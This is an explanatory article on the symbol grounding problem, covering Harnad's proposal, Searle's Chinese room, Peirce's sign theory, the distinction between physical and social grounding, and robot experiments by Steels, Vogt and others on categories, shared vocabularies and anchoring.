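# Physical and social symbol grounding: how symbols get their meaning from perception and from other people

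## What does it mean for a symbol to be grounded?

A symbol, such as a word, is grounded when its connection to the thing it stands for does not depend on an outside interpreter. The word "horse" on a printed page refers to horses only because readers take it to. But in the mind of someone who can recognise a horse and tell it from a donkey, the word seems to be connected to horses without anyone else having to interpret it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system, such as a computer program, could have this second kind of connection. Philosophers, linguists and roboticists have debated his question since, and many now distinguish physical grounding, which one agent achieves through its own senses and actions, from social grounding, which a group achieves by settling on shared words.

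### Thinking as symbol manipulation

Harnad's target was the theory that the mind is a system of symbols and that thinking consists of manipulating them by rules, which dominated artificial intelligence (AI) and much of psychology for several decades. Newell and Simon stated the theory in its boldest form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system that is large enough can be organised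 to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, and allowed that it might be false.

Newell and Simon called the relation between symbols and the world designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Harnad's definition of a symbol system, which he pieced together from Newell, the founders of the theory of computation, and the philosophers of mind Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, does not include designation. He defines a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape, or events in a computer. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, govern how the tokens combine and recombine based only on their shapes, not their meanings. Some tokens are simple and others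 are composites of simple ones. An interpreter can systematically assign a meaning to the whole system, including each token and rule.

For Harnad, a thermostat is not a symbol system. People may describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no string of tokens that expresses the rule and could be taken apart and recombined with other rules. Arithmetic, by contrast, is a symbol system. Harnad (2003), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as the earlier paper, points out that the numeral 2 does not resemble two of anything and that the rules for combining numerals concern only their shapes, yet the resulting strings make sense as truths about quantities. He argues that this sense is in the heads of the people who use the numerals, not in a desk calculator or a sheet of paper covered in sums.

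### The room and the dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) had already argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never states whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use general information about restaurants to answer that he didn't, as a person would.

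Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room doing the program's work by hand. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call the script, the story and the questions. English rules that come with the second batch tell him how to match its characters to those in the first, and rules that come with the third tell him which characters to hand back. The people outside call these his answers. After enough practice, and with good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that the computer understands nothing either, because he has done everything it does, and that it has "only a syntax but no semantics".

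Defenders of AI replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand a word. Another reply, from Yale, bears more directly on grounding. It puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some contact with the things they are about. Searle thought this changed nothing. The man would still be receiving and handing out Chinese characters, without knowing that some came from the camera and others moved the robot's legs.

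Harnad accepted Searle's Chinese room argument and used it to distinguish two kinds of meaning. The symbols in a program have meaning as the words in a book do, because people who already understand them supply it. Harnad calls this meaning extrinsic, or "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. Our own thoughts have intrinsic meaning, because they mean something without anyone interpreting them. If symbols in a program have only parasitic meaning, they cannot be a full model of thought. However, the Chinese room is not a neutral way to establish this. As Harnad noted in 2003, Searle knows that he doesn't understand Chinese because the characters are not consciously meaningful to him. Someone who thinks the whole system might understand Chinese will not treat his experience as decisive.

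Harnad's dictionary example avoids that dispute because it concerns only where a symbol's meaning could come from. Suppose you must learn Chinese as a second language, and your only source is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each unknown string of characters leads you to another, without end. Harnad thought this was difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts, drawing on their first language, their knowledge of the world, word-frequency statistics and guesses about what the writers had in mind. Now suppose you must learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. Harnad thought this was impossible, and a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. In his view, even the entire body of Chinese literature would not help.

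Fodor and others had a standard answer: symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world "in the right way". Harnad did not deny this, but he objected that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of explaining cognition, and that his opponents treated it as a matter of attaching cameras to a finished symbol system. He saw grounding as a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general, since an automated dictionary can do its job with symbols that mean nothing to it, although he suspected that robots and vision systems would work better with grounded symbols. As a symptom of missing grounding, he cited programs that could describe a scene and answer questions about it, but turned out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. This is weak evidence, because a gap in what the programmer wrote down could also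 cause such a mistake.

### Horse, stripes, zebra

Harnad's proposed solution builds symbols up from sensory input, starting with two human abilities. People can discriminate, which means judging whether two inputs are the same and how different they are. They can also identify, which means giving one name to a class of inputs and to nothing else. A person can discriminate without identifying, for example by telling two animals apart without knowing what either is.

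Harnad proposes iconic representations to explain discrimination. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the nervous system forms an analog copy that preserves this shape. To compare two horses, the system superimposes their copies and registers the mismatch, without needing an inner observer to look at them.

Such copies are not enough to identify a horse, because there are far too many of them and the shapes that horses cast blend continuously into those of other animals. The system therefore needs a filter that keeps only the invariant features, which reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the filter's output a categorical representation. A few of these representations may be innate, but evolution could not have provided for every category that people would need, so most must come from experience. Harnad had independent evidence that perception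 divides continuous ranges similarly. Two shades on either side of a colour boundary are easier to tell apart than two equally distant shades of the same colour.

On Harnad's account, neither representation means anything yet. The copy no more means a horse than a camera image does. Attaching the name "horse" to the filter's output lets the system respond reliably to horses, but a set of such names is only what he calls an inert taxonomy. The system can utter "horse" when a horse appears, but it cannot state that this is a horse, because it has no "this" or "is" and cannot combine the name with other names to make a claim.

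Names gain meaning when they combine. Suppose a person has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight. The string "zebra = horse & stripes" then defines a new symbol without any new sensory learning. Harnad notes that the Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" is "striped horse". The person could recognise a zebra at first sight from the string and the sensory representations behind "horse" and "stripes", so the new symbol inherits its grounding from the old ones. Harnad claimed that one could generate the rest of a natural language just by combining a grounded stock of elementary names with a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all". He argued that some set of symbols must have a direct sensory basis, but did not claim that "horse" is one of them.

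The features that ground a symbol don't have to be correct from the start. Harnad borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke in which people first apply the word "gold" to any shiny yellow metal, and later discover fool's gold, which looks the same. They would then need better features, but the old ones were close enough to ground the word while they searched.

Harnad suggested that connectionist models, now called neural networks, could find the invariant features. A network receives an icon and feedback about its name, then adjusts the weights on features and combinations of features until it picks the right name from the confusable alternatives. He thought this also settled a dispute between the symbolic and connectionist schools, because symbolic models could combine symbols, networks could connect them to the world, and neither could do both.

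An old objection is that these features do not exist. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that nothing is common to everything we call a game, and psychologists' experiments on categories seemed to support him. Harnad replied that sensory categories must have invariant features, because otherwise we could not sort things as successfully as we do, and that nobody had yet looked for them properly. Our success does show that the input carries enough information to tell horses from mules, but a large set of overlapping cues might provide that information even if there is no core of features that all horses share.

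The design also suggests a reply to Searle's treatment of the robot. The man in Searle's room receives the camera's output as Chinese characters, which are already tokens with arbitrary shapes. In Harnad's system, the elementary symbols stay attached to representations whose shapes are not arbitrary but derive from the objects themselves, and these representations constrain what the system does with the symbols. There is therefore no separate symbolic level for the man to take over. Harnad proposed testing whether such a system meets the definition of a symbol system and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He granted that passing both tests would not guarantee subjective meaning. In 2003 he defined grounding as the capacity to pick out the referents of one's symbols, and added that a robot might have that capacity, live among us undetected for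 a lifetime, and still have no experience of meaning anything.

### Form, meaning and referent

Researchers who build systems that ground symbols often describe a symbol with the semiotic triangle, a diagram from Ogden & Richards's 1920s book *The Meaning of Meaning*. Its corners are the word, the thought, and the thing in the world. The word and the thing are connected only through somebody's thought. *Anchoring of semiotic symbols* (Vogt, 2003) labels the corners form, meaning and referent, and uses "symbol" for the three-way relation, whereas older usage applied the term to the form alone. In Harnad's example, the form is "horse", the meaning is the categorical representation, and the referents are horses.

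The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had worked out a similar scheme in the nineteenth century. Its three parts are the sign, its object, and an interpretant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* describes as our understanding of the relation between the two. Peirce's 1894 essay *What Is a Sign?* sorts signs by what links them to their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait does. An index has a physical connection with its object, as a weathercock does with the wind that turns it. A symbol, such as the word "bird" or "marriage", has neither link and stands for its object through usage. Peirce traced the term "symbol" back to a Greek word for a contract or convention.

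Peirce's categories of icon, index and symbol do not exactly match Harnad's terms. Peirce remarks that a photograph resembles its subject only because light physically forced it to, and that in this respect it belongs with the indices. So do Harnad's "iconic" representations of horses, whose connection to horses he calls "purely causal". Harnad defines a symbol as a token in a rule-governed system, while Peirce defines it as a sign that works by habit or agreement, and a word in ordinary speech fits both definitions.

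Peirce also saw that symbols alone cannot determine what they refer to. In his example, two men meet on a country road, and one says that the owner of "that house" is the richest man in the district. Once the other is told that it is the house on a hill to his right, about seven kilometres away, he has learned something. But if he goes to a distant village and says that the owner of a house is the richest man in those parts, he tells the villagers nothing unless he also explains how to get to the house from where they are. Peirce concluded that words convey no information until something connects them to the hearer's experience. His example makes much the same point as the Chinese dictionary, except that it involves two people communicating.

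Harnad's 1990 model doesn't explain how two speakers come to use a word the same way. Its network learns the name "horse" from feedback, but Harnad never explains where the feedback comes from. Presumably it comes from someone who already calls horses "horses", so the learner's word matches everyone else's. Names are arbitrary, as Harnad says, and a system left alone could call horses anything. His zebra example has the same gap. Someone who has never seen a zebra gets the description "horse & stripes" from another person, and it works only if both of them mean roughly the same thing by "horse" and "stripes". Harnad includes producing descriptions and responding to them among the human abilities that a theory must explain, but he describes no conversation. Two machines built to his plan, with teachers who spoke different languages, could each pass both of his tests and still not understand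 each other's words.

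## What separates physical grounding from social grounding?

Harnad explained how one system might connect its words to the world, but he left open how two speakers come to use a word in the same way. Researchers now call these problems physical and social symbol grounding. In *The Grounding and Sharing of Symbols* (2006), the roboticist Angelo Cangelosi defined the first as each individual's ability to create an intrinsic link between things in the world and internal categories, and the second as the collective negotiation through which a group selects shared words and their grounded meanings. For example, a child learning to tell horses from donkeys is engaged in physical grounding, while a community settling on which animal to call "horse" and which to call "donkey" is engaged in social grounding.

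Cangelosi describes physical grounding as a chain from external entities to internal representations to symbols, with influence in both directions. Horses shape the category a child forms, and the word "horse" can in turn affect how the child represents horses. Learning a category also makes its members look more alike and less like members of other categories. Cangelosi thinks this change in perception makes it easier to form discrete categories, which can then serve as symbols and combine into statements.

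The definition stops at internal categories, while the chain continues to words. The inconsistency is small, but it concerns the link between a category and a word, where physical and social grounding meet. Each speaker has to form that link individually, but the group determines which word is right. Later authors disagree about which kind of grounding the link belongs to.

### How the terms arose

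In *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* (1997), Steels and Vogt asked how a group of robots could create meaning and language together, before the group's part of the problem had a separate name. Vogt (2002), in *The physical symbol grounding problem*, then proposed a different definition of a symbol, as a coupling between an agent's surroundings and what it senses and does. On this definition the link to the world is part of the symbol, so there can be no ungrounded symbols. Vogt (2006), in *Language evolution and robotics*, explains that Harnad's question then becomes the hard technical problem of how to build the three-way relation between form, meaning and referent, which Vogt calls the physical symbol grounding problem.

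Vogt divides grounding into sensing and processing the surroundings, forming a category, and attaching a label. He regards labelling as trivial if any arbitrary label will do, but if the label has to match what others say, the agent must learn a convention. Physical grounding in this sense could still involve other agents. The robots in Vogt's 2002 experiment developed their names for objects through language games, scripted exchanges in which a speaker names something and a hearer works out what is meant.

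The term "external symbol grounding" has a different origin. Belpaeme (2006), of the University of Plymouth, used it in a call for papers for a workshop that July. He invited work that treated language as linking what goes on in the head with processes between people, including emotion, customs and artefacts. The invited speakers included Cangelosi, Vogt and the psychologist Stephen Cowley. Worgan and Damper (2006) called human communication the clearest example of "externally grounded cognition" in their workshop abstract, *Grounding Symbols in the Physics of Speech Communication*. Belpaeme, Cowley and MacDorman (2007) then edited a special issue of the journal *Interaction Studies*, which the publisher reissued as a book, *Symbol Grounding* (2009). The book's description contrasts its approach with a "classical view" of grounding as an individual process, and presents language as an external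 resource that allows people to acquire categories and concepts.

Cowley's "external" view of grounding goes further than Cangelosi's definition of social grounding, which allows an individual to form categories alone and then agree with others on words for them. On Cowley's view, other people and their language help to form the categories. Cangelosi reported Cowley's idea that adult and child jointly control language development, each adjusting to the other, but did not build it into his definition. Vogt and Divina, in *Social symbol grounding and language evolution* (2007), read Cowley's "external" grounding as Cangelosi's "social" grounding, meaning symbol grounding in populations. By 2011 Cangelosi was also writing "external/social" as one term. Most researchers who build robots have little reason to distinguish the two, but Cowley means more than that a group agrees on its words.

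Vogt and Divina also concluded that social grounding is probably harder than physical grounding. In their view, the hardest part of physical grounding is the relation between referent and meaning, which is often complex and changes over time. Social grounding adds the difficulty that a new word fits indefinitely many possible meanings, as the philosopher W. V. Quine had argued, so a hearer cannot directly tell which one the speaker intends. In a simulation they ran, agents understood each other only about 60 percent of the time. However, the programmers gave these agents ready-made categories. The simulation therefore shows that agreeing on words is hard even when everyone starts with the same categories, but it does not show that forming the categories would have been easier.

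### From the origin of language to a single conversation

According to Cangelosi, social grounding happens on three timescales. The slowest is the evolution of language, in which our ancestors started without explicit symbols and collectively developed languages for talking about the physical world, their inner states and their society. The next is language learning. Children acquire their group's language by imitating parents and peers, and learning continues into adulthood, when variation and competition between words can slowly change the language itself. The fastest is a single conversation, in which the speakers settle on a local interpretation of an expression and keep using it. People can also negotiate symbols other than words this way, as they have done with shared sets of drawings in experiments.

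"Negotiation" describes what happens on some of these timescales better than others. When a language begins, nobody's word has priority. A child learns words that are already settled, and will mostly have to give up a private name for horses. Two people in conversation do negotiate, but usually with words whose ordinary meanings they already share. A robot experiment on one timescale is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, robots that invent a vocabulary from nothing may show how conventions could begin, but not how a child learns English.

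Vogt (2006) divides time differently, using a scheme from the linguists Simon Kirby and James Hurford that distinguishes individual learning, the cultural evolution of languages over historical time, and the biological evolution of the capacity to learn them. This scheme separates the history of a language from the evolution of the brain, which Cangelosi's evolutionary timescale does not clearly do, but it has no separate timescale for what happens within one conversation.

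### Linking symbols to each other

*Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Cangelosi, 2011) divides the problem into three sub-problems. The first is how an agent can autonomously link symbols to referents, including objects, events and internal states. The second is how an agent can autonomously relate symbols to one another. The third is how a society of agents can autonomously develop a shared set of symbols.

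The two-part definition leaves out the relationships between symbols, which were central to Harnad's account. A robot that can only name horses and stripes when it sees them could not use his description of a zebra as a horse with stripes. It would need to combine symbols it has already grounded to give a new one meaning, an ability Cangelosi calls grounding transfer. The same process can also produce a symbol for something that doesn't exist, such as "unicorn" from "horse" and "horn".

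Until an agent can do this, Cangelosi says, its signals are only indices, like simple labels, animal communication and a small child's early words. He credits Peirce with the distinction, but in Peirce's 1894 essay an index has a physical connection with its object and a symbol depends on usage. An isolated name that a community has agreed on would thus be a symbol for Peirce but an index for Cangelosi, so the choice of definition affects whether a robot that learns twenty names has succeeded in grounding any symbols. Of the sub-problems, Cangelosi judged that researchers had made the least progress on the transition from indices to symbols.

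Cangelosi also explains Harnad's word "intrinsic" as "autonomous", which changes the question slightly. Harnad wanted the connection between symbol and referent to hold without an interpreter, whereas autonomy concerns who made the connection. Suppose programmers install a horse detector in a robot and wire it to the word "horse". The robot can pick out horses without anyone interpreting its output, but it did not establish the link itself. Harnad, who allowed that a few human categories might be innate, would have less reason than Cangelosi to object to this robot.

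### Where the boundary falls

Some authors use "physical" and "social" for different links within one agent. *Robot Navigation in Unseen Spaces using an Abstract Map* (Talbot, Dayoub and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that finds its way through buildings it has never entered by using signs, floor plans and spoken directions. The paper defines physical grounding as linking internal concepts to the real world, so a robot can do it without words by turning sensor readings into a map. Social grounding links shared symbols to those internal concepts. For example, a robot given the description "Isla's office is between the entryway and printer" has to turn the words into a spatial relation it can use to search.

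In this example, people named the office before the robot arrived, and the robot has to learn what they mean. No group negotiates anything. On Cangelosi's definition, this would be social grounding only in the sense that a child's learning is. Talbot and colleagues recognized this difference, noting that most experiments with groups of robots had used symbols for concepts the robots already had, while a human language is imposed on them from outside.

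Vogt disagrees with Talbot and colleagues about how physical and social grounding relate to the semiotic triangle, which links form, meaning and referent. For Vogt, an agent achieves physical grounding when it completes the whole triangle, even if no other agent knows its label. Social grounding begins when several agents try to make their triangles match. For Talbot and colleagues, physical grounding is the side of the triangle between referent and meaning, and social grounding is the side between meaning and form.

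Kennington and Plane (2017) distinguish three kinds of grounding in *Symbol, Conversational, and Societal Grounding with a Toy Robot*. Symbol grounding connects words with features of what they denote, such as "red" with a visual quality. Conversational grounding records what has happened between two or more people so that they can use it later. Societal grounding connects both of these with the uses of language that a community accepts. In their example, an adult says "that's a pine cone" to a child who is handling one. The adult knows what the term denotes from societal grounding. The child learns to link the term with the object's look and feel through symbol grounding. Through conversational grounding, both establish that the child has now heard the name.

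Researchers would classify the child's new link between "pine cone" and the object in different ways. Kennington and Plane count it as symbol grounding, the individual part of their scheme, even though an adult supplied the word. Talbot and colleagues would count it as social grounding, because it attaches a shared word to a concept. Under Cangelosi's definitions it is both physical and social grounding, since the child forms a category from experience but gets the word through cultural transmission. These researchers don't disagree about what the child did, but they use the terms differently. A claim that a robot "has social grounding" could therefore mean that it learned some words from people or that it helped to create a vocabulary, which is a much larger achievement.

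### Four agents

Suppose a robot alone on a beach sorts stones by sight and gives each kind a random string of letters. By Vogt's definition, it has achieved physical grounding if its categories have some function for it, because he and Divina define a meaning as a representation that does something for the agent. It has not achieved social grounding, because a second robot with the same categories but different strings would not understand it. By Cangelosi's 2011 standard, the strings also remain indices unless the robot can combine them.

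Agents can share words without having any categories behind them. Many computer simulations of language evolution work this way. The programmer gives every agent the same list of meanings, which are themselves just symbols, and the agents converge on a word for each one. Vogt (2006) objects that real speakers have different experiences and therefore different meanings, and that many such simulations let the hearer observe the speaker's meaning directly, which makes the word redundant. Similarly, Searle in his Chinese room produces acceptable Chinese but connects none of it with anything. These agents share word forms, which a human observer can interpret.

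Searle's answers in the Chinese room have neither physical nor social grounding by Cangelosi's definition, because he defines social grounding as developing a shared lexicon of *perceptually grounded* symbols. The definition of Talbot and colleagues gives the same result, since there are no internal concepts for the words to attach to. Under these definitions, an agent can have physical grounding without social grounding, but not the reverse. This follows from how the definitions are worded. If social grounding meant only using words as the community accepts, Searle's answers would qualify, so the definitions cannot settle whether such use is enough for meaning.

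The adult with the pine cone has both kinds, as do two robots that recognise the same objects and have settled on names for them. But symbols can be shared to different degrees. If one robot uses "bado" for red things and another uses it for things on the left, they will pick out the same referent and appear to agree while the only red object is on the left, but not after someone moves it. Vogt and Divina therefore distinguish communicative success, where the hearer identifies the intended referent, from communicative accuracy, where the hearer arrives at the intended meaning. Cangelosi says that a group's symbols should refer consistently to the same things, or to some of their properties, which allows either standard.

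A desk calculator has neither physical nor social grounding, because it has no category for pairs of things and has not agreed with anyone on what "2" stands for. A thermostat responds to room temperature but also has neither kind of grounding, because it has no symbols to ground.

### Similar names for other ideas

The roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended an approach to AI that, much like the thermostat, has contact with the world but no symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence has to rest on what its body senses and does in its surroundings. He argued that symbols were no longer necessary, because many direct connections between sensing and acting, running in parallel, could produce intelligent behaviour. His proposal is an alternative to physical *symbol* grounding. Vogt agrees that intelligence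 needs a body and an environment, but objects that human language is symbolic, so a theory without symbols cannot account for it.

"Physical" has another meaning in Newell and Simon's "physical symbol system", where it means only that the symbols are patterns in matter. A program's symbols can therefore be physical in this sense and still be ungrounded, which is the problem Harnad described.

Psychologists of conversation use "grounding" in yet another sense. Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) opens with two pianists who want to play a Mozart duet. They must coordinate on content, by playing the same piece, and on process, by matching their entrances, loudness and tempo. Both require common ground, meaning mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, which the pianists must update "moment by moment" as they play. Clark and Brennan hold that all collective actions, including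 conversation, depend on common ground. In earlier work, Clark and Edward Schaefer proposed that speakers have grounded a contribution when they mutually believe the listener has understood what the speaker meant.

If one person says on the telephone that a meeting is on Tuesday and the other answers "Tuesday, right", they have grounded the remark in this sense. Neither has learned anything about what "Tuesday" means, and no symbol has gained a new connection to the world. Clark and Brennan ask whether a particular utterance has been understood, a question that arises even when the speakers' words already have meanings. The two kinds of grounding can also happen together. If two people putting up a shelf start calling an oddly shaped bracket "the wing", they add to their common ground and create a new shared name, on the fastest of Cangelosi's timescales.

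## How does a single agent tie a symbol to what it perceives and does?

Harnad proposed that a filter between the senses and the symbols picks out the features that separate horses from other animals, but he described the filter only in outline. Psychologists have since looked for its effects in people, and roboticists have built machines that form their own categories. The robots in this section date from 1997 to 2015. Their sensors and learning methods are out of date, but simple enough that a reader can follow every step from a sensor reading to a name.

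### How learning a category changes perception

Harnad's evidence for the filter was that colours look more different across a category boundary than within a category, an effect called categorical perception. It can involve separation, where members of different categories look less alike, and compression, where members of the same category look more alike. But colour perception reveals little about learning, because it is basically much the same whatever language people speak, and the boundaries depend on innate detectors. People have to learn most of their categories, so psychologists asked whether learning a category could have a similar effect.

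Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019), in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, tested this with black-and-white textures that participants had never seen before. They built the textures from small patterned squares scattered at random, so that no single spot identified the category, and called the two categories Kalamites and Lakamites. Six features distinguished the categories in the easiest version, and three in the hardest. Participants sorted 400 textures, and a computer told them after each one whether they were right. Before and after training, they also judged how different pairs of textures looked.

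About half of them learned to sort the textures with at least 80 percent accuracy. To these learners, textures from different categories came to look more different, and textures from the same category somewhat more alike. The others had the same number of trials and the same feedback, but their judgements did not change significantly, which rules out mere exposure as the cause. However, people who have learned two names might call things different only because their names differ. The researchers therefore also recorded the brain's electrical activity. Among the learners, an early response that psychologists usually link to perception changed after training, and the change went together with the separation between categories in their judgements. This makes it less likely that only their use of the names had changed.

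Learning does not always have this effect. In *Haptic Categorical Perception of Shape*, blindfolded people who learned to classify 3D-printed objects by touch became better at telling apart objects on opposite sides of the category boundary, but according to the article, learning labels need not alter perception. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues point out that zebras and giraffes already look so different that people can tell them apart without learning to see them as more different. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad describes the learned effect as much weaker than the one for colour.

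Neural networks show the effect too, and researchers can measure it in them directly. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000), in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, trained ten networks on 256 images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles of various sizes and positions. Each network had five "hidden" units between its input and output, so it represented each image internally as a point in a five-dimensional space. The researchers measured how widely the points for each shape spread around their average, and how far apart the averages of the four shapes were.

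| Stage of training | Spread within a shape | Distance between shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.315 | 0.15 |
| After learning to sort the shapes | 0.2 | 1.14 |
| After also learning their names | 0.172 | 1.16 |

Before training, the points representing the four shapes overlapped. To sort the shapes, a network had to respond to any image with the largest example of its shape. This training pulled each shape's points together and pushed the four groups apart. Adding an arbitrary name slightly strengthened both effects. The networks could later learn a new name from names they already had, which the previous section called grounding transfer.

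Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, say it is not yet clear whether categorical perception is essential to categorising or only a by-product. If it is a by-product, an agent could learn to pick out horses, and so ground the word "horse", without horses coming to look different to it. The experiments also leave open a gap in Harnad's own account, because both the people and the networks learned from someone who already knew the right answers.

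### The discrimination game

In 1996, Luc Steels, who supervised Vogt's doctorate in Brussels, proposed a method that needs no teacher, called the discrimination game. An agent picks one object in view, called the topic, and looks for a category that fits the topic and nothing else in view. If it has no such category, it creates one. *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary* (Vogt, 2015), the published version of Vogt's 2000 dissertation, describes a form of the game that works roughly as follows.

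1. The agent measures every object in view and describes each one with a few numbers, called features.
2. It compares each object with its stored prototypes, which are typical examples, and assigns the object to the category of the nearest one.
3. It looks for categories that cover the topic but none of the other objects. These are distinctive.
4. If it finds any, the game succeeds, and the agent can use one of them as the meaning of a word. If it finds none, the game fails, and the agent adds a new prototype based on the topic.

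Let *C*(*t*) be the set of categories that cover the topic *t*, and *C*(*k*) the set that cover another object *k* in view. The distinctive categories are those in *C*(*t*) that are not in *C*(*k*) for any *k*.

Suppose an agent measures only brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has prototypes at 0.3 and 0.8. It sees three objects with brightness 0.2, 0.35 and 0.8, and the topic is the one at 0.2. The prototype at 0.3 is the nearest one to both the topic and the object at 0.35, so they fall into the same category and the game fails. The agent then adds a prototype at 0.2. When it plays again with the same objects, the object at 0.35 is still closer to 0.3, so the topic has the new category to itself and the game succeeds.

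The agent created this category because it needed to tell two particular objects apart. Without the object at 0.35, the old category would have been enough. An agent's categories therefore depend on which objects it happens to see together.

The agent's categories also depend on where it stands. The boundary between the two darker categories is now at 0.25, halfway between their prototypes. If the agent moves and the same topic measures 0.26, the topic falls back into the category around 0.3 along with its neighbour. The game fails again, and the agent adds another prototype at 0.26. It now has two categories for one object and cannot learn from the game that they belong together.

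Vogt's version limits this growth in two ways. When a category helps two robots communicate, its prototype moves a tenth of the way towards the object it matched, so that it becomes more typical of what the robots see. The agent also keeps several sets of categories, from coarse to fine, and prefers the coarse ones because they are more likely to apply again when the view changes. With four features per object, the coarsest set can hold one category, the second 81 and the third 6,561. The robots mostly used the second set.

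Steels's original version repeatedly divided a sensor's range into halves instead of using prototypes. Steels and Vogt used this method in their 1997 robots. In the brightness example, it would split the range at 0.5 and then the lower half at 0.25, which also separates 0.2 from 0.35. Vogt preferred prototypes partly because people do not seem to divide the world into halves.

### Two robots and four lights

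The mobile robots in Vogt's 2002 article came out of his doctoral research, and Vogt (2001), in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, gives figures for an experiment from that research. Two LEGO robots shared a small arena with four lights at different heights. Each robot had four light sensors at those heights, so the sensor level with a light usually gave the highest reading. The robots started with no categories and no words.

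In each game, the two robots took turns to spin on the spot and record what their sensors detected. A computer split the recording into peaks and treated each peak as a light. It then divided each sensor's highest reading in a peak by the largest of the four sensors' readings, which cancelled out most of the effect of distance. The lowest light, for example, might be described as 1.00 for the lowest sensor, 0.02 for the next and 0 for the other two. Each robot played discrimination games with these descriptions. The robots then played a guessing game, explained in the next section, in which one named a light and the other guessed which one it meant.

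A single game could take a minute and a half, and the robots' batteries lasted about an hour. Vogt therefore recorded the sensor data from 1,000 games and replayed them on a computer in ten runs of 10,000 games each, with the roles and topics chosen at random.

The robots quickly learned to distinguish the lights almost every time. In a separate test in the dissertation, where they played only discrimination games and did not communicate, they succeeded about 98 percent of the time. Agreeing on names took longer and was harder than forming categories. The success rate was high after about 1,000 games, and by the end of a run the hearer picked the right light in just under 80 percent of games. Random guessing would have succeeded 23.5 percent of the time. The highest possible rate was about 79.5 percent, because the robots stood in different places and did not always detect the same lights.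 Another version of the experiment in the dissertation levelled off at around 55 percent, even though its robots could usually tell the lights apart.

These rates come from the same recordings the robots learned from. Vogt estimated that the recordings allowed about 7,000 different games, so a run of 10,000 must have repeated many situations. The results therefore do not show how well the names would work in a new arena.

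A robot saw the same light differently from different positions, so it did not always put the light in the same category. In one run of the dissertation's experiment, a robot had one category for the lowest light in which only the lowest sensor gave a strong reading, and another in which the second sensor also picked up some of the light. Across the 2001 experiment, the robots used far more categories than words. They used 16 words successfully, about seven of them often. A light had two common words on average, but one usually dominated, and a word hardly ever stood for more than one light. In his 2002 article, Vogt wrote that the robots usually named an object with only one word, even though they might interpret the object differently each time.

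Harnad expected an agent to find something constant in its sensory input and attach a name to it. In Vogt's robots, much of the constancy came from the word, which linked several categories to the same light. Vogt concluded that communication is very helpful for grounding symbols, and that categories and words develop together.

The grounding in this experiment was therefore not purely physical, since the names came from a game between two robots. After each game, the robots had to find out whether they had meant the same light. Vogt's attempts to let them do this physically had failed, so he let the computer compare their descriptions instead. The person who designed those descriptions knew that the strongest sensor identified the light, so the feedback relied on knowledge that the robots did not have. The experiment shows that a word can link many views of one thing when the speakers have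 a reliable signal that the thing is the same, but not that a robot could work this out alone.

### Keeping a symbol attached to one object

A robot that can recognise cups may still lose track of a particular cup. In 2000, the roboticists Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti called this the anchoring problem. They defined anchoring as "creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and percepts" that refer to the same physical object.

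Suppose someone asks a robot to bring the red cup on the table. The robot has to find something in its camera image that fits the description and connect the symbol to it. As the robot moves, the cup's image changes in size and shape, and a box may hide it for a while. The robot has to keep connecting each new image to the same symbol, and when the cup comes back into view, it has to decide whether this is the cup it saw before. Being able to recognize red cups is not enough, because there might be two on the table. Anchoring would also address Harnad's complaint about programs that lost track of a telephone.

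Coradeschi and Saffiotti used "symbol" in the older sense of a token inside a program. They asked how to keep such a token, which may well have come from a programmer, connected to a thing. Vogt (2003) suggested treating an anchor as a connection between form, meaning and referent, so that the word can stay the same while the categories associated with it change. In his 2001 experiment, the word "tyfo" became the dominant name for one of the lights, while several categories continued to compete for that light. Vogt argued that the robots could therefore use the word when the light was absent, but the experiment did not test this. It also included only one light at each height, so recognising a kind of light and keeping track of an individual light were the same task. With two red cups, they are different tasks.

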